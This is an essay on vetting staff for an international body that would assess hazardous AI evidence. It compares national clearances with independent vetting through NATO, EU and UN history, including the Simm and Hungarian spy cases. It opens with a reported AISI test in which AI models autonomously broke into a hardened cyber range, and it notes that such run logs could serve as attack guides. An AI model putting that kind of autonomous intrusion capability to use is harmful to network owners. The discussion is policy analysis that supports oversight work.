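# National clearance or independent vetting for staff who assess dangerous AI evidence

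## The two choices: who checks the staff, and who employs them

An international body that ruled on dangerous AI systems would have to make findings of fact, such as that a particular model can break into a well-defended company network with no human help. National governments already make such findings. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, published one about two models from the American company OpenAI. No international body has that job yet. If states created one, its assessors would handle material that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, and those states would have to decide who checks the assessors and who employs them. Alliances, weapons inspectorates and international courts have faced both questions for decades and have answered them in different ways.

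The British test ran on Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network for practice cyberattacks (a cyber range). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, although its builders had not planted a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 finished runs, at $429. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, its highest risk level.

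That result is safe for anyone to read, but the evidence behind it is more dangerous. Zorz (2026) explained in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only an objective, and reached it by doing security research, devising new techniques, and building or repairing their own tools. A full log of a successful run could therefore give a criminal or a hostile state instructions for attacking networks that follow good practice, along with some of the software.

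An assessor would probably need the log if anyone disputed the finding. Zorz listed the test's limits: nobody was defending the network in real time, one of Windows' main protections was off, and the software patches dated from before September 2026. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services from a better starting position than AISI had intended. A government whose leading company faced restrictions would cite the router error to dispute the result. To respond, an assessor would have to read, step by step, what the models did and judge whether they would have got in from the intended starting position. The assessor might also want to repeat the test on a corrected network, which would require access to the model with its safeguards off, as AISI had.

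Hazardous AI evidence is material that proves what an AI system can do and could cause harm if it leaked. It includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), working attack methods, and classified intelligence about who is using them. Much of it is easy to copy, so an AI assessor who turns traitor may be able to pass on a working attack tool as a file, not just describe it as a weapons inspector might describe a factory.

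### What a background investigation draws on

Before a state gives someone access to secrets, it runs a background investigation, checking the person's identity, records, finances, contacts and conduct to judge whether they can keep those secrets. If it is satisfied, it grants a national clearance, a formal decision that the person may see secrets up to a given level.

NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), which binds the alliance's members, is a good guide to what a clearance check involves. The applicant fills in a questionnaire. Investigators then confirm the date and place of birth, establish every citizenship the applicant has held, and search police and security files. For access to the most sensitive material, they also look into the applicant's finances, education, employment and military service. They interview people who can give an unbiased account of the applicant,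 and often the applicant too. If part of the applicant's life is hard to check, for example because they spent years working abroad, investigators can ask the other country to run its own checks.

Investigators check a person's finances for heavy debt, which can make the person easy to bribe or pressure, and for unexplained wealth, which may mean the person has already taken a bribe. Bank and credit records help with both, as do tax files where national law lets investigators see them.

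The check is effective because its sources are independent of one another. An applicant can leave a foreign business partner off the questionnaire, but the partner may turn up in a bank transfer, a former colleague's recollection or a security service's file. The omission then counts against the applicant, since NATO treats deliberately lying or withholding information on the form as a ground for concern in itself. Other problems, such as debts or a relative whom a foreign service could threaten, are less decisive and need not lead to refusal if the applicant's loyalty is otherwise beyond dispute. Weighing them takes judgement, and two honest officials could reach different conclusions from the same file.

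### Why an international body cannot run one alone

In independent vetting, an international organisation does its own checks and then decides whether to grant access. It can copy the questionnaire used for national clearance, telephone universities, read an applicant's publications, interview the applicant and search public sources. These checks leave out the parts of national clearance that are hardest for a determined liar to defeat.

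Criminal and security files belong to states, and an international body has no right to open them. It has no police force to search a flat or obtain a court order for bank statements. It can ask applicants for their own statements, but a person with something to hide will leave out the incriminating account. Former employers and neighbours can refuse to talk to its staff, and anyone who lies to them will usually face no penalty. The lack of an intelligence service may be the most serious gap, because the most important fact about a recruited agent, such as a meeting with a foreign case officer, tends to appear only in intelligence services' records.

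In *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*, an Oxford lecture he gave as the UN's second Secretary-General, Hammarskjöld (1961) conceded that the organisation could not have an investigating agency comparable to those of national governments. It had to accept their help in obtaining information and records on possible recruits, but the Secretary-General kept the right to make the final decision on all the facts.

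That right is only about as useful as the file it rests on, and the state that supplies the file has its own interests. A state's investigators want to know whether a person might betray that state or its allies. NATO's criteria accordingly cover espionage, and links with foreign intelligence services that may threaten the alliance or its members. Such criteria would not exclude an applicant who secretly works for the intelligence service of the state doing the clearing. Allies can more or less accept this because they already share many of their secrets. Among rivals it is the central difficulty, because the government that knows most about an applicant may be the one that wants to plant a spy.

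### Four combinations

The two choices are separate, though people often treat them as one. An expert on loan from a government may not hold that government's clearance, and an organisation may hire its own staff without vetting them itself.

Seconded experts are on loan to an international body from a government, which usually keeps their posts open and often pays their salaries. Career international staff work for the body itself, which pays them, and they may not take instructions from any government. Either group could hold national clearances or go through independent vetting, so there are four possible arrangements.

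| | A government lends the person | The international body employs the person |
|---|---|---|
| **A state vets** | NATO, for officials and officers on loan from members | NATO, for its own staff |
| **The body vets** | UN peacekeeping, in part: governments supply the soldiers and the UN screens them | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which grants its own clearances to its inspectors |

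NATO appears twice because its directive applies the same rule to people "employed by, or seconded to" its bodies. NATO needs the authorities in their home country to confirm that they have a clearance. The peacekeeping entry is a weak match because the UN looks for past misconduct, a much narrower check than a background investigation. No well-known institution fully vets borrowed experts itself before showing them secrets.

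The choice of employer, shown in the table's columns, determines who pays the assessor and who can recall them. Whoever checks the staff, shown in the rows, can also cut off an assessor's access to the evidence. For example, a career official of an AI body might have an international salary and no job waiting at home, but still need a national clearance to see the evidence. Her government cannot dismiss her, but it can withdraw her clearance, and she can then no longer read the logs on which her finding depends. The government may have an excellent reason, or it may dislike the finding she seems likely to reach. Her employer would struggle to tell which without seeing the evidence against her, which may itself be secret.

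### Independence: the Charter, secondment and immunity

The standard rules on the independence of international staff are in the UN Charter of 1945. Article 100 forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise to respect the international character of the work and not to try to influence the staff. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, following regulations that the General Assembly sets. The "paramount consideration" in hiring is efficiency, competence and integrity. Recruitment on a wide geographical basis also matters, but it comes second.

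The obvious alternative to these rules was national control of the staff. Hammarskjöld recalled that the first plan for the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had nine national secretaries, each bringing a national staff. The League's first Secretary-General, Eric Drummond, built a single international secretariat instead. In 1945 the commission preparing the UN considered a milder form of national control, under which an official could be appointed only with the consent of the official's government. The proposal's sponsor argued that the Secretariat could not work without the confidence of governments, and that requiring their consent would secure that confidence. The great majority of states voted against the proposal because they expected governments to use it to put political pressure on the Secretary-General.

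A compulsory national clearance comes close to reviving that proposal. If nobody may take up a post without one, a government can veto an appointment by refusing to clear the candidate, whatever Article 101 provides. National clearance could still be right for an AI body, since the sponsor had a point about confidence, and a government is unlikely to open its most dangerous files to people it knows nothing about. But drafters would have to address the conflict with the Charter's principle.

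Secondment raises a different worry. The same commission doubted that officials could put the international interest first if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future". An expert who will return to a ministry in eighteen months can be influenced by what it would like to hear, even if nobody issues an improper instruction. Hammarskjöld still wanted some seconded officials, particularly for tasks calling for a diplomatic or technical background, and reported that they did valuable work. But he thought a secretariat would come under serious strain if more than about a third of its staff were on short-term appointments. He also advised against assignments in which an official's nationality might embarrass the official or the parties. That advice would be hard to follow at an AI body, since experts from the few countries with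 leading AI companies would often be judging either a company from home or its foreign competitor.

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives officials the privileges and immunities they need to work independently. Most importantly, a state may not prosecute or sue them over their official acts. An assessor who reports that her own country's model has crossed a threshold should not have to fear arrest on her next visit home. But immunity also makes secrets harder to protect, because national secrecy laws work partly by threatening leakers with prison. Selling an attack method to a criminal gang is hardly an official act, and the UN's 1946 convention on immunities requires the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity where it would obstruct justice and the UN's interests allow a waiver. Still, the UN, rather than the state whose secret was leaked, decides whether to waive immunity. Before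 handing over hazardous evidence, a state would want to know how the UN would decide.

### Four tests

The most basic job of a staffing arrangement for an AI body is to catch disloyal people. Some sell secrets for money, some give in to threats, and some are agents from the start. A thorough national clearance offers decent protection against the first two, but none against an agent whom the clearing state planted. Independent vetters don't have this built-in conflict of interest, but they may miss all three kinds because they have access to so little information.

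The arrangement must also keep governments from steering the staff. A government can influence an assessor through salary, promotion, recall and the power to withdraw a clearance. A rule like Article 100 bans governments from using that influence but does not remove it.

Expertise also matters to the choice of employer, because very few people can read the log of a novel network attack and tell whether a broken router explains it. Most of them probably work for AI companies, security firms or government cyber agencies. Even AISI sought outside help with its Zero Energy range. Constantin reported that AISI built the range with the American security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. An international body that relied wholly on career staff would have to persuade such experts to leave their jobs permanently. If it borrowed them instead, it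 would get people with current skills, along with any ties they have to their employers.

Finally, a rival state must be willing to let these particular people see its secrets, and to believe them when they rule on somebody else's. Good rules may not be enough to persuade it. Hammarskjöld gave his lecture while the Soviet Union was accusing him of bias over the UN operation in the Congo, and he opened it with a remark that the journalist Walter Lippmann attributed to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev: "while there are neutral countries, there are no neutral men". Two weeks later, Hammarskjöld told a press conference that everyone has ideals and attachments, but that a person of integrity can still act neutrally. That may well be true of most international officials, but it doesn't help a government that has never met the assessor and has to decide from her passport and employment terms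 whether to let her in.

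## NATO and the European Union: each state clears its own nationals

NATO members seldom vet one another's nationals, because they have agreed to accept each other's clearances. If Portugal clears a Portuguese citizen to read alliance secrets, Norway does not run its own check before she receives a Norwegian document. The European Union works in much the same way. This saves a lot of duplicated effort, but it also means that every member depends on the honesty and competence of all the others' security offices.

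### From the post to the clearance

Under NATO's 2020 directive, managers decide which posts need a clearance and at what level, since they usually know best which papers the work involves. The lowest classification, NATO Restricted, requires only a briefing and a need to see the material. The three higher classifications, NATO Confidential, NATO Secret and Cosmic Top Secret, normally require a clearance.

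The person's home country then runs the background investigation. Each member has a National Security Authority, the office responsible for protecting shared secrets and for clearances. For Confidential and Secret, investigators must cover at least the last five years of the applicant's life. For Cosmic Top Secret, they must cover ten years, or seven if they also conduct interviews. They need not look at the years before the applicant turned 18, so a check on a 23-year-old programmer may cover only five years.

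If the home authority is satisfied, it grants the clearance and confirms this to NATO on a short form, normally sent through official channels rather than carried by the applicant. The form gives her name, date and place of birth, nationality, the highest level of classified information she may see, and an expiry date. Apart from a line for remarks, it has no room for what the investigators found, so NATO does not learn how easily she passed.

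A clearance lasts at most ten years for Confidential and Secret and seven for Cosmic Top Secret. To renew it, the staff member fills in another questionnaire. Her NATO employer compares it with its own security and personnel records, then sends everything to her home authority. That authority can also ask the host country (Belgium, for NATO headquarters) and any other ally where she has lived to search their records.

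A state often needs the host country's help to clear a national who lives abroad. Someone who has worked in Brussels for fifteen years has few recent records at home, and her bank, neighbours and friends may all be Belgian. The directive partly allows for this. When a state renews a Cosmic Top Secret clearance for the second time or more during one unbroken stay abroad, it should consider a fuller investigation, with at least two interviews. National clearance still suits people on short secondments better than career staff, because governments know less about their nationals the longer they stay abroad.

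If a NATO body learns damaging information about a staff member between renewals, such as large debts she has hidden, it must report this to the authority that cleared her. That authority alone decides whether she keeps her clearance. If it suspends or revokes the clearance, it must tell her employer immediately, and the employer must deny her access to classified material. The directive gives NATO no procedure for contesting the decision.

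### What the employer can still do

NATO bodies do have some control. A clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets. Her employer decides which ones she needs for her work, so it can keep a cleared official away from a particular file without questioning her loyalty. It is also better placed than her home government to notice odd behaviour. Under the directive, NATO bodies are to use line managers and access controls to pick up warning signs, and to make staff report changes in their personal circumstances.

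A NATO body may also continue a person's access after their clearance expires, provided the home authority confirms that the renewal is under way. The body must accept the risk and review its decision every six months. The directive sets no final deadline, so NATO need not lose a useful employee because their government is slow to renew the clearance.

Other exceptions deal with scarce skills. An interpreter without a suitable clearance may work even with Cosmic Top Secret material if the job needs a native speaker and the head of the NATO body, or of the relevant headquarters division, approves the access in writing. The interpreter may see only specified documents and use only computer systems set up for that task. If the only person who understood an unusual attack had no clearance, an international AI body might follow NATO's example and show that person just the relevant part of a log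 on an isolated machine.

NATO is much stricter about citizens of countries outside the alliance who serve in a member state's own armed forces or ministries, such as an Australian officer in a British headquarters. Britain could give the officer NATO secrets for a specified NATO task, but only if it was willing to share its own secrets of the same kind and level with Australia. The officer would need a clearance at least as rigorous as a NATO national's, and Britain would need enough legal control over the officer to punish a leak. Even then, the officer could not see nuclear information.

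The sharing condition is in effect based on the assumption that the officer's government may learn whatever he reads. This causes little difficulty between Britain and Australia because they are close intelligence partners. In an AI body, the same condition would bar a Chinese assessor from American evidence unless the United States was already willing to show that evidence to China, in which case the assessor's clearance would protect little.

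### Herman Simm

Estonia joined NATO in spring 2004. That June, Herman Simm, who had been spying for Russia for nine years, became head of the security department at the Estonian Defence Ministry. The post also made him Estonia's National Security Authority.

The Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* sets out Simm's career. He had been a Soviet police officer and a KGB informant. After independence he rose to head Estonia's national police, lost that job in 1995 and moved to the Defence Ministry in August. That summer he agreed to work for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. He had access to top secret material from November 1995 until May 2008. He was the National Security Authority until November 2006. In that post he exchanged secret documents with NATO, the EU and foreign states, and issued the certificates that allowed Estonian officials to read them.

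Police arrested him on 19 September 2008 and established that he had gathered at least 386 classified documents for the SVR, of which 362 came from foreign states and international organisations. Most were Confidential and 52 were Secret. He had also collected at least 2,908 internal documents that were not state secrets. News reports usually count pages instead. The Associated Press (2019) put the total at more than 2,000, and *Simm sold 3,000 pages of intelligence to the Russians* in Maclean's put it at nearly 3,000. The police figures are minimums, so he may well have passed on more.

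In February 2009 an Estonian court sentenced Simm to twelve and a half years in prison under a plea bargain and ordered him to pay 20 million kroons (about $1.6 million) in damages. Another court found him eligible for parole in December 2019.

Accounts differ on the damage Simm caused. Der Spiegel's *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* draws on a classified 141-page NATO report that ranked him as the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history. According to the magazine, he had access to most of the classified NATO documents that Estonia received, and he passed on material about the purchase, installation and use of encryption systems, among other things. He also gave Moscow the names of Russians known or suspected to be spying for NATO.

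Lobjakas (2009) had earlier reported a milder view in *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole*. Officials said that Simm had not exposed any agents, and Raivo Aeg, director of the Security Police, said there had been "no irreversible catastrophe". Aeg's agency had checked Simm's background and missed the treason, which gave it some reason to play down the harm. NATO's assessment probably deserves more weight, at least on what happened to NATO's secrets.

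### How a spy passed the checks

The Estonian Security Police explained that a routine background check in 1995 had found nothing to prevent Simm's appointment. The law at the time gave the agency ten days to complete a check. Later checks, for his access to state secrets, found nothing suspicious either. The review adds that Simm had not yet been recruited "at the time of security check". That may be true of the check before the ministry hired him, but it doesn't excuse the later ones, because by the review's own dates he was already working for the SVR when he received his access permit that November.

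Estonia was also left without lists of the KGB's officers and agents when the Soviet Union collapsed, although such lists remained in Latvia and Lithuania. Estonian officials had to reconstruct their own lists from indirect evidence, and the Security Police expects that they will never be complete. A check can use only the records a state has, and Estonia lacked the most important ones for a man of Simm's age and career.

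By Lobjakas's account, the official in charge of protecting Estonia's secrets had half a dozen valuable properties and a collection of expensive paintings, and took frequent holidays. His wealth should have given the Estonian authorities another chance to catch him, but they did not ask questions in time, perhaps because nobody was keen to investigate someone in his position.

Simm, a Russian agent, could issue access certificates, so he might have given one to another Russian agent. The police found that he had collected personal data that could help the SVR recruit other Estonians. The Security Police did not say in its review whether anyone rechecked the people he had certified. NATO intelligence officials reportedly went to Tallinn after the arrest, but they did not publish their findings. Other Estonian agencies seem to have run the background checks for his certificates, which would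 have made it harder for him to approve someone with a bad file, and there is no public evidence that he did. But if he had, Estonia's allies could not have known from the confirmations, which record only that a person has passed.

NATO now has 32 members, each with its own authority, and many of the alliance's documents go to all of them, so a spy can obtain those documents through any one weak authority. If, for illustration, each authority had a 1 per cent chance in any year of employing a traitor near the top, and these risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them did would be more than a quarter. A strong authority does not make up for a weak one, because a leak in Tallinn also exposes documents that Washington has kept secure.

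An Estonian clearance was legally equal to an American one, but larger allies did not seem to trust it fully and protected themselves by sharing less. Lobjakas reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany carefully filtered the intelligence they gave to NATO, which probably limited what Simm could steal. He also expected the case to deepen some allies' existing suspicion of newer members.

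A defender of the system can fairly reply that national services caught Simm. The Security Police opened a criminal case in May 2008 based on counterintelligence work, watched him until September, and gathered evidence with help from partner services abroad. According to the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank, one of his Russian handlers had led Western services to him. NATO had no detectives to investigate him and no court to try him. Its visible response was to cancel the accreditation of two Russian diplomats at its headquarters.

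That reply is good but limited, although national services took thirteen years to find the spy. It also supports counterintelligence more than clearance. The Estonian Security Police wrote that a background check is "not a miracle remedy" and only reduces the risk somewhat. The Estonian authorities also wanted to find the spy, because he was working for a country they regarded as a threat.

### The EU adds a second decision

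The EU leaves background investigations to the home state, as NATO does, but it separates the state's finding from the decision to give access. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet, sets out the procedure in its *Security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013). When the Council's secretariat hires an official who will handle secrets, it sends her completed questionnaire to the authority in her home country. The state investigates and, if the result is satisfactory, gives an assurance that it knows of nothing that casts doubt on her loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. The secretariat may then authorise access.

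If the state does not give that assurance, the official can ask the secretariat to hear her, and the secretariat can ask the state to explain its decision as far as national law allows. If the state stands by its conclusion, she gets no access. The secretariat can also suspend or withdraw access on its own initiative if it learns that she poses a risk. An EU institution can therefore refuse access to someone her government has approved, but it cannot overrule her government's refusal.

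This second decision offers some protection against a planted spy if the institution has information of its own. It does much less to protect an honest official whose government withdraws its assurance because it dislikes her work. The secretariat may ask for clarification, but if the state confirms the adverse information, she must lose her access. She can appeal against the secretariat's decision under EU staff rules, but she would have to challenge the investigation itself under the law of her own state, which conducted it.

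The EU's investigations cover the same periods as NATO's: five or ten years of a person's life, or seven if there are interviews. Its renewal rules are somewhat stricter. The Council requires a review of top secret clearances at least every five years, compared with every seven for NATO, and of lower-level clearances at least every ten. If a review runs late, the state can extend the old clearance by up to twelve months, after which the official must move to work that does not require a clearance.

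The European Commission, the EU's executive, has similar rules. Its *Personnel Security* chapter limits an authorisation to five years at any level. The Commission may extend it for up to a year if the home state reports nothing adverse within two months of being asked for a renewal. It can also grant temporary access for up to six months while an investigation continues, but never to top secret material.

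A 2022 proposal would give all EU institutions and bodies a single set of rules on information security (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)119*). In June 2026, member states were still working through a revised draft of its chapter on classified information (Council of the European Union, *Information security in the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union*, 2026).

### Experts on loan to Brussels

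The Commission also borrows staff from governments, mainly for knowledge it lacks, and calls them seconded national experts. The European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) govern these loans across the Commission, including its AI Office. The European Commission's *SNE recruitment* (2026), a vacancy notice from February, confirms that the rules still apply.

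An expert must normally come from a public administration and have worked there for at least a year. The employer keeps paying the expert's salary throughout the secondment. The first secondment lasts between six months and two years, and extensions can bring the total to four years, or six in exceptional cases. Applications go through the country's Permanent Representation, in effect its embassy to the EU.

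The Commission tries to keep these experts independent, largely by limiting what they can decide. They may not take instructions from any government, and they and their employers must confirm in writing that they know of no conflict of interest. They may not hold middle or senior management posts, even as stand-ins. Unless a director-general gives them a specific mandate, they attend outside meetings only as observers or in a delegation led by a Commission official. The Commission alone approves the results of their work and signs any resulting official documents.

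These limits work well when a permanent official can judge the expert's advice. They would be weaker at an AI body, where the official who signed a finding might have to take the expert's word that a model had broken into a network unaided.

Where a post involves secrets, a permanent official can take it up and then wait for the result of the investigation, but a seconded expert must arrive with a valid national clearance. The Commission then issues an authorisation for the length of the secondment. At almost every stage, the Commission depends on the good faith of the expert's government. That government employs, pays, nominates and clears the expert. It can also end the secondment at three months' notice, or without notice if its "essential interests" require this.

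### When the state that clears is the suspect

In October 2025 several European news outlets alleged that Hungary's government had not shown that good faith. *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán’s Secret Brussels Spy Network* (Panyi, 2025) described how the Information Office, Hungary's foreign intelligence service, had tried to recruit Hungarians working for the EU between 2012 and 2018. Panyi, who writes for the Hungarian investigative outlet Direkt36, interviewed more than a dozen insiders, nearly all of them anonymous. Their accounts cover a period when Viktor Orbán's government was in dispute with the Commission over media freedom, the courts and the misuse of EU funds.

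According to these sources, intelligence officers posed as diplomats at Hungary's Permanent Representation. One of them, whom Panyi calls V., befriended a Commission official, met the official two to four times a year, and eventually asked the official to sign a recruitment paper. V. offered money for an organisation the official cared about. The official refused. Another official described being invited to Budapest for a consultation at the foreign ministry, which turned out to be a meeting with one person in a shopping-centre café. That person asked for internal Commission documents and appealed to patriotism, but this official also refused. Other staff said officers had pressed them to change the wording of Commission reports.

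The most worrying allegation concerns a diplomat called E., who had spent months asking Hungarian officials in Brussels about their work and colleagues. Panyi reported that the Information Office then placed E. in a counterintelligence unit of an EU security department as a seconded national expert. Two of the officials recognised the name and wrote to warn the department. A member of its staff replied that the matter was not serious, because E. had not worked on anything relevant to Hungary and would be leaving within days. One of the officials believed E. had had access to the whole personnel database.

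If the story is true, E. would have had no trouble with a clearance, because E. worked for the state that issued it. The EU's criteria on links with foreign intelligence services resemble NATO's. They exempt contacts authorised in the course of official duty and rely on the home authority to report the rest.

Clearance may also have helped the Information Office choose its targets. One Commission official pointed out to Panyi that each request for a background investigation shows the home country which of its citizens are about to handle sensitive material, so the EU in effect "paints a target on its own people". The investigators' file could be even more useful to a recruiter, who could use any weakness it records to put pressure on the person. Panyi's sources did not say that Hungary had used clearance files this way. Nor did they say that it had withdrawn anyone's clearance as punishment,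 though American loyalty investigations of UN staff had raised a similar fear decades earlier.

The Commission opened an inquiry under Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for budget and anti-fraud. Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026) reports the inquiry's findings from a document dated April 2026. The inquiry concluded that Hungary sent intelligence officers to its mission between 2013 and 2016, and that they approached Hungarian officials for detailed information about the Commission's work. From 2015 the officers were so conspicuous that Hungarians in Brussels knew about them, which seems to have made them less effective. The Commission believed the activity stopped in 2016, earlier than Panyi's sources remembered.

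The inquiry found no serious security breach. *EU clears Hungary’s Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe* (Zsiros, 2026) reports that the Commission also said it had no evidence that the officers had recruited any of its staff. The Commission cleared Olivér Várhelyi, now a commissioner, who was Hungary's ambassador to the EU from 2015 to 2019 and denied knowing about the network. Péter Magyar, Hungary's incoming prime minister and a former diplomat at its EU mission, had earlier said that Várhelyi "did not reveal the whole truth".

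Four Hungarian government bodies, including the Information Office, ignored Panyi's questions, and Hungary's mission in Brussels did not respond to a request for comment on the inquiry's findings. TVP World reported that the Hungarian government had denied the allegations.

The inquiry confirmed the main point, that an EU member had used intelligence officers against the EU's own staff. Its finding that nobody was recruited is much weaker. The Commission admitted that it had only "limited tools" and could not attribute responsibility to anyone except the officers. It had to rely largely on what people chose to tell it, and any official who had secretly signed V.'s paper would have had good reason to keep quiet. Press reports of the findings do not cover E.'s secondment, so that allegation still rests on Panyi's sources.

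Under EU rules, the Council's secretariat may suspend an official's access if it learns that she poses a security risk, but it must also notify her home authority. The Commission's rules contain the same duty to notify. This duty makes sense when the official is suspected of working for Russia, but it is awkward when she is suspected of working for her own government, because the institution has to tell that government about the suspicion.

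Honest officials also came under suspicion. István Szent-Iványi, a former Hungarian deputy foreign minister, wrote on Facebook that people now saw Hungarian employees as potential spies (Euronews, 2025). Some of those employees had turned the recruiters down and tried to warn the EU. A Hungarian clearance could not restore their reputation, because the suspicion stemmed from the Hungarian government itself.

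### Why allies accept one another's clearances

Both organisations have kept the system despite these failures, partly because common standards give each member a rough idea of what another member's clearance means. The standards also allow some checking. The Council's secretariat periodically assesses how member states protect EU secrets, with the agreement and participation of the national authority concerned. Such visits are better at finding flawed procedures than at identifying untrustworthy staff. Before Estonia joined NATO, experts inspected its system for protecting state secrets and found that it met the alliance's requirements, although Herman Simm headed the department responsible.

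Legal obligations also help. EU members must assist one another's background investigations, subject to their own laws, so an applicant cannot escape scrutiny just by having lived in another member state. NATO staff with access to secrets must confirm in writing that they understand the consequences of a leak under their national law. The threat of punishment is credible because the state that clears a person can usually also prosecute them, as Estonia prosecuted Simm.

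But the standards and obligations depend on governments wanting to enforce them, and a common enemy gives them a strong reason to. Simm sold secrets that included battle plans for Estonia's own forces, so Estonia stood to lose at least as much from his treason as any ally. The Information Office, however, wanted to know what the Commission planned to say about Hungary, and the Hungarian government stood to gain from every leak.

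Allies trust each other less when they doubt that they still have the same enemy. The Belgian newspaper *De Tijd*, which worked with Panyi, found that Belgium's services now give Hungary mostly low-risk intelligence, mainly because of Orbán's friendliness towards the Kremlin rather than the spying in Brussels. Belgium could do this quietly while Hungarian clearances remained formally valid. An AI body would find it harder, because an assessor who received only low-risk evidence could not judge whether a model was dangerous.

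## The United Nations: American loyalty investigations of UN staff, 1949 to 1986

NATO and EU members investigate their nationals because those people will read secrets. The United States investigated Americans at the United Nations whatever their work, including doctors and farming advisers. Formally, it only advised the UN. But by the 1960s the UN would not put an American on its payroll until the investigation was finished, so the US government could block an appointment by giving an unfavourable answer or none at all.

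### A secret arrangement

In *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, a secret message to 62 diplomatic posts, Matthews (1953) recalled that the United States had at first strongly supported letting the Secretary-General choose staff freely. For the UN's first few years, the US government neither recommended Americans for posts nor cleared them.

By autumn 1949 the State Department had begun to worry about American communists in the UN Secretariat. It secretly arranged with Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, to tell him when it objected to an American employee or candidate. Because the evidence was classified, it could explain its objections only very briefly.

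It is unclear whose idea this was. Matthews described it as the department's response to its own concerns. The National Archives' *Classification 138*, a guide to the FBI's files on the programme, says Lie asked for the clearances, over objections from the Soviet Union, Canada and UN staff groups. Later in 1953, State Department officials were still trying to find out how the arrangement began, and the editors of the department's published papers found no record of it in the files.

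Lie did not believe he could dismiss anyone for being a communist, so to act on an American objection he had to find another ground in the staff rules. Employees could therefore lose their jobs without learning the real reason, and without Lie having seen the American government's evidence.

### The hearings of 1952

In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York began investigating American communists at the UN. By February 1953 it had indicted nobody but had publicly criticised both the UN and the State Department. Two congressional subcommittees also held inquiries. *Plate Glass and Politics*, an article by Finkelstein in the Harvard student newspaper, describes how the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee opened its hearings in New York in October 1952. Its acting chairman promised to keep out of UN affairs, but when Lie told his staff not to discuss official UN business, the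 chairman accused him of obstructing the inquiry.

Several witnesses refused to say whether they had belonged to the Communist Party or taken part in espionage, citing the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment protection against self-incrimination. Such a refusal proves nothing, but American newspapers and senators were treating these employees as probable spies. Lie suspended some of them or put them on leave, and then dismissed them.

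Other governments asked whether the Charter allowed the investigations. A Norwegian delegate, C. J. Hambro, complained on American television that they had created a bad atmosphere, and pointed out that staff were supposed to serve only the organisation (AAP's *Loyalty Probe Under Fire*).

Lie asked three lawyers for advice: a former US attorney general, a Belgian professor of international law, and the man who had run Britain's wartime censorship. They told him not to employ any American if he had reasonable grounds to believe that person had engaged, or was likely to engage, in espionage or subversion against the United States. They also said that Washington should give him the information he needed to decide, and that every member state should respect his sole responsibility for the staff.

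The advice gave Lie the authority he thought he had lacked. Following it also meant predicting what people would do, and such predictions are hard to make fairly and tend to depend on people's opinions and friends. Matthews reported that India, Canada, France, Sweden and several other countries had considerable reservations about accepting the advice in full. Some delegates said privately that it would put staff so much under their governments' control that the UN could no longer recruit independent people.

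Matthews expected that if the General Assembly blocked the removal of subversive Americans, Congress would either withhold money from the UN or make it illegal for Americans to work there without clearance. A senator had already introduced a bill with criminal penalties. Matthews also expected most members to back the lawyers' advice only if they were convinced that American support for the UN depended on it. In April 1953 the Assembly settled for a resolution that quoted the Charter's rules on staff independence and expressed confidence in the Secretary-General, but did not mention the lawyers.

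### How Executive Order 10422 worked

President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office. Under the original text, in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422*, a loyalty investigation began when the Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of an American employee or candidate. The Civil Service Commission, the US government's personnel agency, then searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police. It also consulted the person's schools, former employers and referees.

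If the Commission found anything derogatory, the FBI carried out a full field investigation, questioning people who knew the applicant. Internationally recruited staff always received the full investigation. The FBI's report went to one of the Commission's regional loyalty boards. If the report was unfavourable, the person could ask for a hearing and then appeal to a national board. The Secretary of State passed the outcome to the Secretary-General, with as much of the reasoning as the boards thought security allowed.

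President Dwight Eisenhower amended the order that June. He replaced the regional and national boards with a single International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, and this change removed the right of appeal. The board's findings became "advisory opinions" in the new text. The Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) includes later presidents' amendments. Under that text, the usual check is a search of government files, and the FBI investigates only if the search reveals something derogatory. The board must give the person a written statement of the allegations and a chance to bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, but it may rely on confidential information that the person never sees.

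The board had to decide whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty "to the Government of the United States". It could consider spying, sabotage and whether the person had advocated revolution. In the 1953 version it could also consider "sympathetic association" with any group that the attorney general had listed as communist, fascist or subversive.

The test did not measure whether candidates were competent or whether they would resist instructions from governments, which the Charter requires of every UN official. A CIA informant would have passed, but a scrupulously independent economist might have failed for attending politically suspect meetings in the 1930s.

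The Secretary-General's test was slightly different. On the lawyers' advice, he had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person was, or was likely to be, engaged in subversion against the United States. Matthews hoped that the American findings would persuade him in each case, and thought the difference between the tests would help convince other members that Washington was not trying to destroy the Secretary-General's independence. In practice the difference was small, because both tests concerned danger to one member, the United States, and the Secretary-General had little information beyond what it gave him.

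In 1953 Lodge, the new American ambassador to the UN, told Eisenhower that investigators faced about 2,000 cases there and 1,500 at other international agencies. He asked Eisenhower to support a request to Congress for $1 million just to begin the work (Lodge 1953, *The United States Representative at the United Nations (Lodge) to the President*).

### Hammarskjöld's response

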